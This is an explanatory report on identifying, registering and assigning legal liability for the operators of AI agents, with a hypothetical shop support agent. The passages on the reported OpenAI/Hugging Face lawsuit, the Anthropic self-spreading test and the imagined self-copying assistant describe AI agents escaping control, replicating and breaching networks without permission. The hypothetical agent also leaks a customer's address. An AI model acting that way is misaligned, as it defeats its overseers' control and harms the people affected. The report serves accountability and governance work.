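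Legal process protects people only as well as the courts do, and governments that persecute their critics can issue court orders too. Escrow therefore seems a sensible compromise for bookings and payments, where the customer usually has to give a name anyway. It is much harder to justify as a condition for publishing political opinions, because some speakers are safe only if nobody has a record of who they are.

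### Why honest operators go first

An operator who plans to harass people has a strong reason to avoid identifiers, while an honest operator may gain from them. Let a be the chance that a site admits an identified agent and b the chance that it admits an unidentified one. If a successful visit is worth v to the operator and being identifiable costs c, including the expected cost of being held responsible, then identifying the agent pays when:

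(a − b) × v > c

Suppose a visit is worth $2 and being identifiable costs an honest operator 5 cents per visit but would cost a harasser $50. These invented figures show how a site's policy affects them:

| The site's policy | a | b | Gain from identifying | Honest operator | Harasser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks agents that identify themselves and misses most others | 0 | 0.9 | −$1.80 | Stays unidentified | Stays unidentified |
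| Admits identified agents and misses most others | 1 | 0.9 | $0.20 | Identifies the agent | Stays unidentified |
| Admits identified agents and catches most others | 1 | 0.1 | $1.80 | Identifies the agent | Stays unidentified, but rarely gets in |

Refusing unidentified agents would therefore give honest operators a good reason to sign up, provided that the site welcomes agents that identify themselves. It would not persuade the harasser to sign up, but it would keep out most of the harasser's agents. It might also lead the harasser to steal an identifier or pay someone to register one.

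The policy also depends on telling agents from people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that services used only by agents could require identifiers, but that this would be harder for services that people also use. Tests similar to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, might help for a while. Channels built for agents, such as automated payment services, are therefore likely to require identifiers before ordinary websites do. Liability could speed this up. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's workshop expected platforms to demand strict identification if held liable for what agents did on them.

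A messaging platform has both human and automated users, so refusing every account without an identifier would also exclude anonymous people. The platform could instead ask for an identifier only when an account's behaviour showed that software was running it. The instant replies from "northgate_77" at all hours would be a good reason to ask, and the platform could suspend the account until its operator responded.

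## Registers of operators and the record of company ownership registers

An identifier helps an investigator only if somebody has recorded who it belongs to and checked that the name is correct. Company registers do this for companies, with mixed success, and several legal scholars want similar registers for AI agents. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) treats the registration of autonomous agents as part of the infrastructure governments need before rules about AI can take effect. Agent registers are too new to have produced results, but the UK has recorded who controls its companies since 2016.

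### What operators would have to file

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, bases a voluntary scheme on company law. It has three tiers:

| Tier | What the register would hold | What an injured person could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A unique identifier for the agent | A label to quote in a complaint |
| Standard | The agent's function, the responsible deployer, the data it may access and how autonomous it is | The name of a company or person to contact |
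| Full | All of this, plus a surety bond and an agreed procedure for disputes | Money set aside to pay a claim |

Operators who chose the standard tier would get legal protections. Werbach models these on limited liability, which caps what a company's owners can lose. Courts could withdraw the protections from operators who abused them, and unregistered agents could still operate without them. The scheme would therefore appeal mainly to businesses with something to lose, and hardly at all to harassers.

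The "Autonomy Under Law Architecture" in *Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, is much stricter. It would require registration of every agent that does anything consequential. The person or company responsible for deploying the agent would file three things before it first acted:

- a founding record of who created the agent, who owns it and on what authority;
- a mandate setting out what the agent may do, whom it must consult in doubtful cases and how to shut it down;
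- a cryptographic fingerprint that ties the entry to a particular system.

The register would record each change of ownership, control or legal status as a new entry, and nobody could alter an old entry without leaving evidence. If the agent copied itself, the copy would need its own entry, linked to the original's, before it did anything. The copy could never have more authority than the original, and cancelling the original's authority would cancel the copy's too.

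Banks, airlines and other participating businesses would refuse to deal with unregistered agents, making it harder for those agents to buy computing power, make payments or obtain data. An unregistered agent could still use an openly available model on its operator's own computer and send abuse through any platform that did not participate.

The public part of this register would leave out names. People could look up an agent but not search for a person, and the detailed records would be in a private system open only to the parties concerned. This would protect operators' privacy, but if the woman receiving insults found an entry for "northgate_77", she would learn only that somebody had accepted responsibility for it, and would still need a legal process to get the name. The paper lists empirical validation among its open questions, so the design is still a proposal.

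*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes registering an organisation instead of each agent. This organisation, an "A-corp", would be a company run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people. It would have a secure digital certificate, and the law would recognise an act as the company's only if it carried that certificate. The company's AI manager could give subordinate agents limited permission to use the certificate. Anyone with a properly certified contract could trace it to the owners, however many agents had worked on it.

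### What governments have enacted or proposed

No jurisdiction appears to have enacted a general duty to register AI agents as of early December 2026. The closest law is the EU AI Act of 2024, which sets up a database of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must register itself and the system before putting it on the market. The entry lists the provider's contact details, the system's intended purpose, whether it is still on sale and the countries where it is available.

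Public authorities that use these systems must generally register as well, but private companies usually do not have to. If a recruitment firm uses an agent to reject job applicants, the database should list the company that built the system but might not list the recruitment firm. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that most agents probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

| Jurisdiction | Position by early December 2026 | Whom an entry would identify |
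|---|---|---|
| European Union | Enacted for high-risk systems | The provider, and public authorities that use the system |
| Estonia | Bill approved by the government on 12 November | The individual an agent acts for |
| Vietnam | Draft law presented to the National Assembly in October | The owner or lawful manager of a piece of software |
| Singapore | No bill; the government is considering whether it needs a national register | For public agencies' own agents, the responsible officer |

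Estonia's bill has attracted the most attention. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that it would amend the Public Information Act to let people register a unique code for software acting on their behalf. The government first announced the idea in June, and one aim was that people would not have to give an agent their entire digital identity, according to *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026). *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) explains that the plan only extends the country's existing systems for identity and delegated authority, and gives agents no legal rights. Some newspapers had taken the idea to mean that it would.

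The government has also scaled back its plan to let companies register agents and to let each person register several. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that only individuals will be able to register at first, with one agent each. Authorities could use the shared register to check whom an agent was acting for, but because registration would be voluntary, a missing code would not show that a human had acted. The consultation lasted 12 days and drew criticism from practitioners, state bodies and lawyers, according to the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026).

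In Singapore, the member of parliament Tin Pei Ling proposed a register that would let anyone verify an agent's identity and mandate. According to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), the minister who replied, Jasmin Lau, supported the aim but wanted to build on emerging industry standards first. Singapore's government technology agency is building an internal register of AI agents used by public agencies and the officers responsible for them. This modest project may produce evidence sooner than a national scheme, since the government can order its own staff to comply.

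The United States has no comparable federal duty. The proposed AI AGENT Act would direct the standards agency NIST to identify technical standards for authenticating agents, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. A commentary in Fortune (2026) promotes a Delaware proposal for an "artificial intelligence company", a new legal form that would give injured people a defined entity to bring claims against. However, the public may not be able to see who owns such a company. Delaware does not require an ordinary limited liability company to name its owners in its public filing, so the new form would need a stricter rule to help investigators find them.

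### What happened when countries registered company owners

In 2016 the UK began requiring companies to name the people who control them, usually anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes. The public could search the entries for free, but Companies House, the agency that runs the register, had very little power to verify them.

Global Witness, an anti-corruption group, analysed the data in *The Companies We Keep* (2018). More than 4,000 of the people listed as controlling companies were under two years old according to the register, and five people together controlled more than 6,000 companies. One person may lawfully control many companies, and many of the infants' ages were probably typing errors. Still, false names can also get onto a register that doesn't catch such errors.

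Kevin Brewer, a British businessman, had already shown this by registering a company in the name of Vince Cable, the minister then responsible for Companies House, without Cable's knowledge. Brewer told the authorities what he had done. In 2018 he became the first person the UK successfully prosecuted for this kind of false filing, and had to pay about £12,000 in fines and costs. People who hid their false entries faced much less risk of prosecution.

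The UK tried a stricter design in 2022 for overseas companies that own British property. A regulated professional, such as a lawyer or accountant, had to verify a company's information before it could register. Advani, Poux, Powell-Smith and Summers found in *Catch Me If You Can* (2023) that the public still could not see who was behind about 71% of the properties (some 109,000 of 152,000). Most of these gaps came from the scheme's design rather than from owners breaking the rules. For example, a company acting as trustee could appear as the owner, and the public could not see who benefited from the trust. Since August 2025, people have been able to apply for some of this information about trusts.

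In March 2024, Companies House gained powers to question and reject suspicious filings. It opened voluntary identity checks in April 2025 and made them compulsory for new directors and controlling owners from 18 November 2025, with a transition year for existing ones. Directors and owners can prove their identity online with a photo document or through an authorised firm, and they receive a personal code that links their roles at different companies.

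These checks should make invented people and stolen names much rarer, but they do not establish that the person named controls the company. Someone who accepts £500 to pose as an owner can pass the check with a genuine passport. It is too early to tell whether the checks have reduced the number of such nominees or replaced fictional owners with real people who know nothing about the business.

Starting in 2024, the US Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury. The reports went into a database that was open to law enforcement but not to the public. The Treasury expected about 32 million companies to report. In March 2025 it exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies registered to do business there subject to the requirement. An investigator who traces an agent's bills to an anonymous American company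 can therefore no longer expect to find its owner in that database.

In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule opening company ownership registers to the general public, because it seriously and unjustifiably interfered with owners' privacy. Authorities kept their access, and the court accepted that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the data. EU legislation passed in 2024 follows this approach but ties legitimate interest to financial crime, so a victim of harassment might not qualify. A law on agent registers would have to give injured people their own right to apply for access.

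### What makes an entry useful

The ownership registers suggest that a register of operators needs verified names, consequences for false or missing entries, officials who compare the entries with other records, and access for investigators. Each requirement would need some adjustment for agents, which can be copied instantly or exist for only a few seconds, as *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) points out.

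Identity checks take too long to repeat for every copy of an agent. The operator could instead pass one check and receive a credential that its agents use in a limited form. If the operator's entry expired or proved false, the credentials of all its agents would stop working. This works only if the businesses that deal with the agents check whether their credentials are still valid.

Fines do little to deter someone nobody can find. The UK's property register has a better sanction, because an overseas company that fails to register generally cannot sell or mortgage its land. The Land Registry enforces this when somebody tries to complete a transaction, even if the owner is unknown. Payment companies, hosting companies and model vendors could similarly refuse new business from an operator without a valid entry. Restarting the agent on another machine would not help the operator if the new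 host also checked the register.

Reporting rules that nobody enforces may achieve very little. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022), in *The Impact of Beneficial Ownership Transparency on Illicit Purchases of US Property*, studied orders that required title insurers to report who was behind companies buying expensive homes without a mortgage. They found no discernible effect on purchases and suggested weak checking and enforcement as the reason. If that is right, a register of operators would need a budget for inspections from the start.

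Since 2020, UK banks have had to report discrepancies between a customer's ownership details and the company register. Model vendors and payment companies could have a similar duty. If the register names Anna as the operator but Boris's card pays the model vendor and his account receives the profits, an official should ask Anna to explain. A large number of agents under one name would be a much weaker warning sign than a large number of companies, since the average owner on Moltbook had about 88 agents. An address or payment card shared by fifty supposedly unrelated operators would be more suspicious.

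Access has to be quick because vendors may keep their logs for only a short time. An authorised investigator could receive the operator's name within hours, while a victim would apply through a court or regulator. The register should also keep its old entries, in case an agent has changed hands since it acted. Officials should log each search and the reason for it, so that an auditor can spot misuse, such as a police officer looking up an ex-partner.

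### Registering the agent, the operator or the account

Arbel and colleagues describe an imaginary household in 2030 whose AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to improve the internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, and together they end up on a defence contractor's network without permission. It is unclear whether this involves one agent, eighteen or more. Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identity to mean tying each act to a human being, and "thick" identity to mean telling the agents themselves apart. Thin identity is enough to find an accountable person, but Arbel and colleagues want both because they expect the law to need penalties that influence the AI systems directly.

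Registering every agent would also produce an enormous number of entries. If a company's main agent handled 500 tasks a day and created 20 temporary agents for each, it would create 10,000 agents a day, or 3.65 million a year. The entire UK company register lists about five million companies. Software could file the entries automatically, but nobody could review more than a tiny fraction of them.

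| What the register lists | Advantage | Difficulty when agents multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent | Shows what a particular agent was allowed to do | Entries grow without limit, and it is unclear when a modified copy becomes a new agent |
| The operator | One verified entry covers any number of copies and restarts | Does not show which of the operator's agents acted |
| The account | Vendors and payment companies already keep the records | One operator can open many accounts, and an agent on a home computer may have no vendor account |

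The most practical choice is probably to register the operator and require companies to link the operator's accounts to that entry. The operator and its vendors would keep the records of individual agents and hand them over when an investigator had grounds to ask. If an agent spends $3,000 of someone's money without permission, the payment leads to an account, the account to the operator's entry, and the entry to a person. The operator's logs may then show which of 10,000 temporary agents made the payment, but the victim can complain without knowing this.

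An operator could still run an agent that has no accounts with any participating company. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a simplified test by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials. The researchers had made breaking in trivially easy, so the result is weak evidence about well-protected networks, but it shows why a register cannot be the only safeguard. Each copy might run on a hijacked machine whose owner knew nothing about it, and a register of accounts could even point investigators to that owner.

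### The case against a universal duty

A student who runs an agent to sort their email would gain nothing from registering it. If a million such people each spent half an hour on the forms, they would lose 500,000 hours and fill the register with entries that no investigator would need. The US Treasury estimated that reporting its owners would cost a company about $85 if its structure was simple and more than $2,600 if it was complex. Large firms can absorb such costs more easily than volunteers who write free software. The Treasury abandoned domestic reporting partly because it was concerned about the burden on small businesses.

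Registration, like identifiers, works least well against the people investigators most want to find. A fraudster can pay a nominee to register in their place or operate from a country without a register, and identity checks do little to prevent either. A verified nominee can even hinder an investigation if investigators stop looking once they have a name. The register's staff can reduce this risk by occasionally asking the registered person to show that they can stop the agent, which is one of the tests an auditor would use to work out who controls it.

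Experts cited by Daily Baltic warned that Estonia's plan could create security risks and fail to meet its goals. A register connecting millions of people to their agents would be as open to hacking and misuse as an identity provider's records, which is a good reason to collect only what tracing requires: a name, a verified means of contact and the linked accounts.

These objections are strong against registering everyone, but much weaker against requiring registration only for operators whose agents handle significant sums or do high-risk work. Many of these operators already have to identify themselves to a bank or regulator, so the extra cost would be smaller. The law might, for example, cover operators whose agents can spend more than €1,000 a month without a person approving each payment. This threshold should apply to the combined spending of all an operator's agents. Otherwise, someone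 could run ten agents capped at €900 a month each and spend €9,000 a month without registering.

A narrow duty to register would leave out "northgate_77", which insults people without spending much money. A platform could still suspend it, and an investigator could still search vendors' logs. Extending the duty to every agent that contacts strangers would catch more harassment, but it would also put whistleblowers and anonymous critics on a government list. It seems better to begin with agents that handle money or high-risk tasks and find out whether their operators comply.

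### Measuring compliance

An inspector who checks only the register will miss everyone who never registered. Advani and colleagues avoided this by starting with the Land Registry's list of properties owned by overseas companies, then looking for those companies' owners. An inspector looking for the operators of agents could start with payment companies' records.

Suppose the inspector draws a random sample of 400 agents that the law covers:

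| Check | Agents that pass | Share of the original 400 |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has a register entry | 300 | 75% |
| The entry leads to a person with a verified identity | 240 | 60% |
| That person answers within a day and can stop the agent | 180 | 45% |

In the sample, 240 of the 300 entries (80%) had a verified name, but an injured person would have reached someone able to stop the agent in only 45% of cases, with a sampling error of about five percentage points either way. The register's managers should publish the 45% figure rather than the 80%, and a regulator should wait for it to rise before extending the duty to more operators.

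Payment companies' records will not include operators who avoid those companies. Inspectors could test the barriers directly by running unregistered agents that try to open accounts, rent machines and buy model calls, and counting how many succeed. They could also submit applications in the names of invented people and see how many the register accepts. Brewer ran a test of this kind when he registered a company in Cable's name, and he was taken to court for it, so inspectors would need legal authority to do the same.

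## Deciding who is liable once the people are known

A successful investigation may find that one company ran the agent, another wrote its software, a third trained the model, and somebody typed the request that led to the harm. The injured person cannot sue the agent itself, because, as Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains, only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, can owe duties or pay damages. She therefore has to show that at least one of the people or companies behind the agent is liable to her.

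### One support agent, two mistakes

Suppose Fenwick, an online shop for refurbished laptops, rents a customer support agent from a software firm called Tallis. The agent runs on a model from a third company, Orrery. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) reports that companies selling agents mostly get their models from outside providers or adapt open-source ones.

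Dana buys a laptop from Fenwick for $1,200. She asks the agent how long she has to return it, and the agent promises her 60 days. Fenwick's policy allows only 30, so Fenwick refuses her return on day 45. A week later, a man she has been avoiding writes to the agent, says he is her husband, and asks where her order went. The agent sends him her address. Dana spends $2,500 on new locks and a hotel.

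An investigation finds that Tallis's default settings let the agent search every customer's records, whoever was asking. Another customer had complained to Fenwick about a similar leak three weeks earlier, and Fenwick had not changed the settings. Orrery's tests had shown that its model tends to accept false claims about identity, and Orrery had warned Tallis about this.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could foresee | What it had a duty to prevent |
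|---|---|---|---|
| Fenwick (operator) | Whether to use the agent, which records it could open, and which policies it had to work from | Wrong answers about returns and, after the complaint, another leak | Misleading its customers and handling their data carelessly |
| Tallis (software author) | Default settings and identity checks | That strangers would lie to the agent | Probably, careless design that exposes customers' data |
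| Orrery (model developer) | The model's training, and what it told buyers about the model | That the model would believe some liars, though not what Fenwick's returns policy said | Uncertain; perhaps careless testing and a failure to warn |
| The users | Dana controlled only her question, and the man only his lie | Dana, very little; the man, that the agent might believe him | Dana, nothing relevant here; the man, getting her address by deception |

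The man is the most blameworthy of them, but Dana may not want to face him in court, and he may have no money. She is more likely to claim against the companies.

### Fenwick's responsibility for what its agent says

Dana's claim over the false promise is fairly simple because of *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow this. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

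Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Dana would have to prove the same five things:

- Fenwick owed her a duty of care, which a shop normally owes a customer who asks about its terms.
- The statement was false or misleading.
- Fenwick was careless, for example because it never checked the agent's answers against its returns policy.
- She reasonably relied on the statement by keeping the laptop past day 30.
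- She lost money as a result.

If she can sell the laptop for $700, her loss is $500. Fenwick might answer that the correct policy was on another page of its website. Air Canada made a similar argument, and the tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Fenwick would have a better defence if the agent had promised her ten free laptops, because she could not reasonably have believed the promise.

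The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, though those courts could easily adopt its reasoning. Moffatt sued the airline, not the company that built the chatbot, so the case offers Dana little help against Tallis or Orrery. It also does not help with the leak, because the agent made that statement to somebody else.

### When a software supplier acts as an agent in law

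In the older, legal sense, an "agent" is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal, and under their control. The principal is generally liable for what the agent does within the agent's authority. Employers are similarly liable for what employees do at work. Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI* warns that these doctrines do not solve the problem neatly. Software isn't a legal person, so it cannot be Fenwick's legal agent. A court can still treat it as Fenwick's tool, as the tribunal effectively did with the chatbot in Moffatt's case.

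Tallis, however, is a legal person and could be Fenwick's agent. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and none hired him. He alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed him to proceed with his claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. If the employers had handed over a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting applicants, Workday could itself be liable for discrimination.

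The court decided only whether Mobley's allegations were sufficient, and it relied on laws that define an "employer" to include the employer's agents. The ruling would matter a great deal if Fenwick used Tallis's software to screen job applicants. Dana is complaining about a returns policy and a leaked address, so she has no such definition to rely on.

Agency law could still help her in another way, because Fenwick may have to pay for Tallis's carelessness as well as its own if it controlled how Tallis did its work. Fenwick generally would not have to pay for Tallis's carelessness if Tallis worked independently, though it would still be responsible for its own failure to act on the complaint. Orrery is unlikely to be Fenwick's agent, because Fenwick gave it no decisions to make and may never have dealt with it.

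### Negligence and the price of a precaution

In the United States, Dana's main claim over the leak would be negligence. She would have to prove that a company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the leak, and that she suffered a kind of harm the law compensates. California's general rule, which the state Senate Judiciary Committee quotes in its analysis of an AI bill, makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property.

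One way to decide whether Fenwick took reasonable care is to compare the cost of a precaution, B, with the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < (p₀ − p₁) × L

Here L is the size of the loss, p₀ its yearly probability without the precaution and p₁ its probability with it. Suppose a leak would do $200,000 of damage to Fenwick's customers, and an identity check costing $500 a year would cut the yearly chance of a leak from 2% to 1%. The check would prevent an expected $2,000 of harm a year, so leaving it out looks negligent. Courts rarely have figures this exact, but they expect more care where the possible harm is greater.

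Foreseeability would probably be the easiest part of Dana's case. Fenwick might say that nobody could have predicted that its agent would believe this particular man. But *Law at the Speed of AI* says that the law usually requires people to foresee the kind of harm, not the precise way it happens. It also says that companies ought to know about published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions. Fenwick had also received a complaint about the same fault.

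Causation may be harder to prove, because Dana would need to show that a reasonable identity check would probably have stopped the man. If he knew Dana's date of birth and order number, he might have passed an ordinary check anyway.

Liability also depends on the kind of harm. In negligence cases, courts in the United States often refuse compensation for purely financial losses unless the parties had a special relationship. This would make it hard for Dana to recover the $500 from Tallis or Orrery, which had no dealings with her.

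In the European Union, Dana would have a stronger claim over the leak. Fenwick decides how the data is used, so under the General Data Protection Regulation it would have to compensate her for harm caused by a breach of the rules, including distress, unless it proved that it was in no way responsible. Tallis, which handles the data for Fenwick, would be liable only if it broke the regulation's specific rules for such firms or departed from Fenwick's lawful instructions.

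### What California's AB 316 takes away

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred civil defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused" the harm. The rule is section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, passed as Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316). Its sponsor presented it as a guardrail that would hold up as the technology changes, according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025). The law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted".

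The wording covers Fenwick, Tallis and Orrery, and even the man who used the agent to find Dana. But the companies can still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the blame. The California Legislature's analysis says amendments in September 2025 clarified how the bill affects these defences and evidence.

| What Fenwick might argue | Does AB 316 allow it? |
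|---|---|
| The agent decided by itself to send the address | No |
| The man already had the address from a mutual friend | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have known that the agent would believe strangers | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability, though the earlier complaint contradicts it |
| Tallis chose the unsafe default settings | Yes, as evidence of Tallis's share of the fault |

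Under AB 316, Dana still has the burden of proving every element of negligence. The law does not create a new right to sue or give her access to Tallis's records. Defendants may also try to recast the barred argument as a claim that the agent's independence made its behaviour unforeseeable. Judges will have to decide where the barred argument ends and the foreseeability argument begins. The reasonable place to draw the line is at what the company knew or should have tested, because that evidence concerns the company's own conduct.

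California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face shows how a claimant can make that argument. State Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and it rejects the picture of "rogue" AI. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped.

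The state is suing for unfair business practices and public nuisance, so it does not have to prove every element that Dana would. It wants court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests but publicly disclosed only 27, according to the complaint, as reported by Xinhua. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

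No court has yet tested these allegations. Even if a court rules against OpenAI, Dana might not learn much about Orrery from the ruling, because OpenAI developed the models, ran the agents and chose the test, whereas Orrery only supplied a model that other companies used.

### Why product liability may miss both mistakes

Product liability lets an injured person claim from the maker of a defective product, often without proving that the maker was careless. In the United States, the claimant generally has to identify a fault in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. Many courts expect a claimant who alleges a design fault to show that a reasonable alternative design was possible. Dana could point to a version of Tallis's software that lets the agent open a customer's records only after it has checked that customer's identity.

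She would first have to persuade the court that the agent is a product. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes in *Agentic AI Part II* that product liability rules developed around tangible goods and that software-based agents complicate them. The rules also usually exclude purely financial losses, which would rule out recovering the $500.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*). Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes what is evidently the same bill, which would let a court infer a design defect without proof of a specific fault if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not caused solely by something else. This would help claimants who can see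 what an agent did but not why.

The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers makers of defective components. It exempts free software developed outside a commercial activity. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release when they judge whether it is defective.

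But the directive allows compensation only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. A financial loss or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself. The directive therefore doesn't cover the false promise. It doesn't cover the leak either, because the agent disclosed Dana's address but didn't destroy or corrupt any data.

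Now suppose a doctor diagnoses Dana with an anxiety disorder caused by the man's visits. She could claim for that against Tallis and, if the model was itself defective, Orrery. The new rules on evidence would help her:

1. Dana presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the agent's message to the man and her medical report.
2. The court can then order Tallis to disclose relevant evidence, such as its default settings and test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets.
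3. If Tallis fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once Dana establishes a defect, the court presumes the defect caused her disorder if the disorder is typical of such a defect.

A further rule applies to very complex products. If Dana still faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or a causal link after the disclosure, but shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. Tallis can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Dana still has to prove that she has the disorder.

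These rules are much more useful against Tallis and Orrery than against Fenwick, which used the agent but did not make it. A separate AI Liability Directive would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for EU liability rules. Until the EU adopts such rules, claims like Dana's over the false promise will depend largely on national law.

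### Does liability require counting the agents?

Fenwick's agent was easy to identify because it was the only one Dana spoke to. Arbel and colleagues argue that when agents copy themselves and work in groups, courts will first have to establish which AI did what. Otherwise they may blame one agent's principal for another agent's act.

Their concern is easier to understand in a more complicated example. Suppose the man's own AI assistant wrote to Fenwick, and Tallis's software passed the question to an agent belonging to a delivery company, which released the address. Three agents with three different principals are now involved. Dana might sue Fenwick when the delivery company made the worse mistake, although Fenwick could still be at fault for sharing her data so freely.

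Srinivasan (2026) sees the same weakness in AB 316, which assumes a simple chain from developer to deployer to user, and wants lawmakers to require traceable records before harm occurs and courts have to improvise. This seems right when a group's agents belong to different companies. But if Fenwick ran all three agents, Dana would not need to know which one released her address.

The number of agents could still affect how much a defendant pays. If a court counted each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $3.5 million at $2,500 per violation (700 × 2 × $2,500). If it counted the whole attack as one violation by each entity, they would total $5,000. Courts can also count violations in other ways, such as by the number of misleading statements.

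Arbel and colleagues want to count agents for a different reason. They argue that people will often be unable to supervise agents closely, so the law should penalise the AI systems directly. Their proposed AI-run company, the A-corp, would hold money and computing power and lose some of these resources whenever a court awarded damages against it. Its AI managers would then want to prevent leaks because they need the resources for their own goals.

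This depends on AI managers having fairly stable goals and responding sensibly to the threat of losing money. It also does little to help Dana, who needs compensation whether or not the agent learns from paying it. A-corps may become useful for agents that run businesses with little supervision, but a shop's support agent already has an obvious company behind it.

### Reading human fault from an agent's behaviour

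Once the court knows whose agent acted, it still has to decide whether that person was at fault. *Operational Agency* proposes to examine three features of the system, each of which stands in for something courts look for in people:

| Feature of the system | What it stands in for | What it might reveal about the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | Fenwick had told the agent to close as many requests as possible |
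| Predictive processing | Foresight | The agent noted that the man's email address did not match Dana's records, then answered anyway |
| Safety architecture | Standard of care | Nothing stopped the agent from opening a customer's records before it had checked who was asking |

The court would then draw a graph of how the people and AI systems influenced each other. The graph would trace the instruction to close requests to Fenwick, the missing check to Tallis, and the model's tendency to accept what strangers tell it to Orrery. In the article's own example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user never asked for the copying, and the developer can say that the tool has many lawful uses, so both have a defence under existing copyright doctrine.

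The method would help in Dana's case because it directs the court to specific choices the companies made. The third feature is the most convincing, since a missing identity check is easy to verify and a particular company left it out. The first two need more caution because an agent may pursue a goal nobody chose, and its foresight isn't the same as Fenwick's. The note about the email address would count against Fenwick only if its staff could have seen such notes and acted on them. An AI model's written reasoning may also be an unreliable account of what led to its answer.

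In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) is less worried about existing law and argues that AI largely fits within traditional tort law. According to The Regulatory Review, Herbosch proposes targeted refinements and thinks AI creates distinctive liability problems only where systems are complex or benefit third parties. The false promise case supports this view, because the tribunal needed no new law to decide Moffatt's claim. The leak is a harder case, mostly because Dana's position against Orrery is so weak.

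*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. Such a gap could affect Dana if Orrery had discovered its model's weakness and told nobody. Dana has no contract with Orrery, and Orrery's contract with Tallis may limit what even Tallis can recover. A court might decide that Orrery owed Dana no duty of care. Product liability might exclude her losses, and AB 316 would only remove a defence that Orrery might not need. Orrery could then pay nothing, although it was the only company that knew about the weakness.

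### Should the operator or the developer pay?

The argument for holding operators liable is that they chose to use the agent and decided what it could do. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, defends a version of this that he calls the "downstream principle". He argues that a model only recommends an action, which whoever runs the agent can accept or reject. Responsibility therefore moves towards the agent's owner, who ultimately bears it.

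This works well for the false promise. Orrery could not have known Fenwick's returns policy, while Fenwick could have put it in the agent's instructions in a few minutes. It works less well for the leak, because a small shop can reject a bad recommendation only if it can recognise one. Burgess also gives the end user "the final responsibility" for using the service at all. That would be unfair to Dana, who only asked a shop about its returns policy and had no say in how it answered other people. But his argument allows the blame to shift to anyone who negligently offered or accepted a service.

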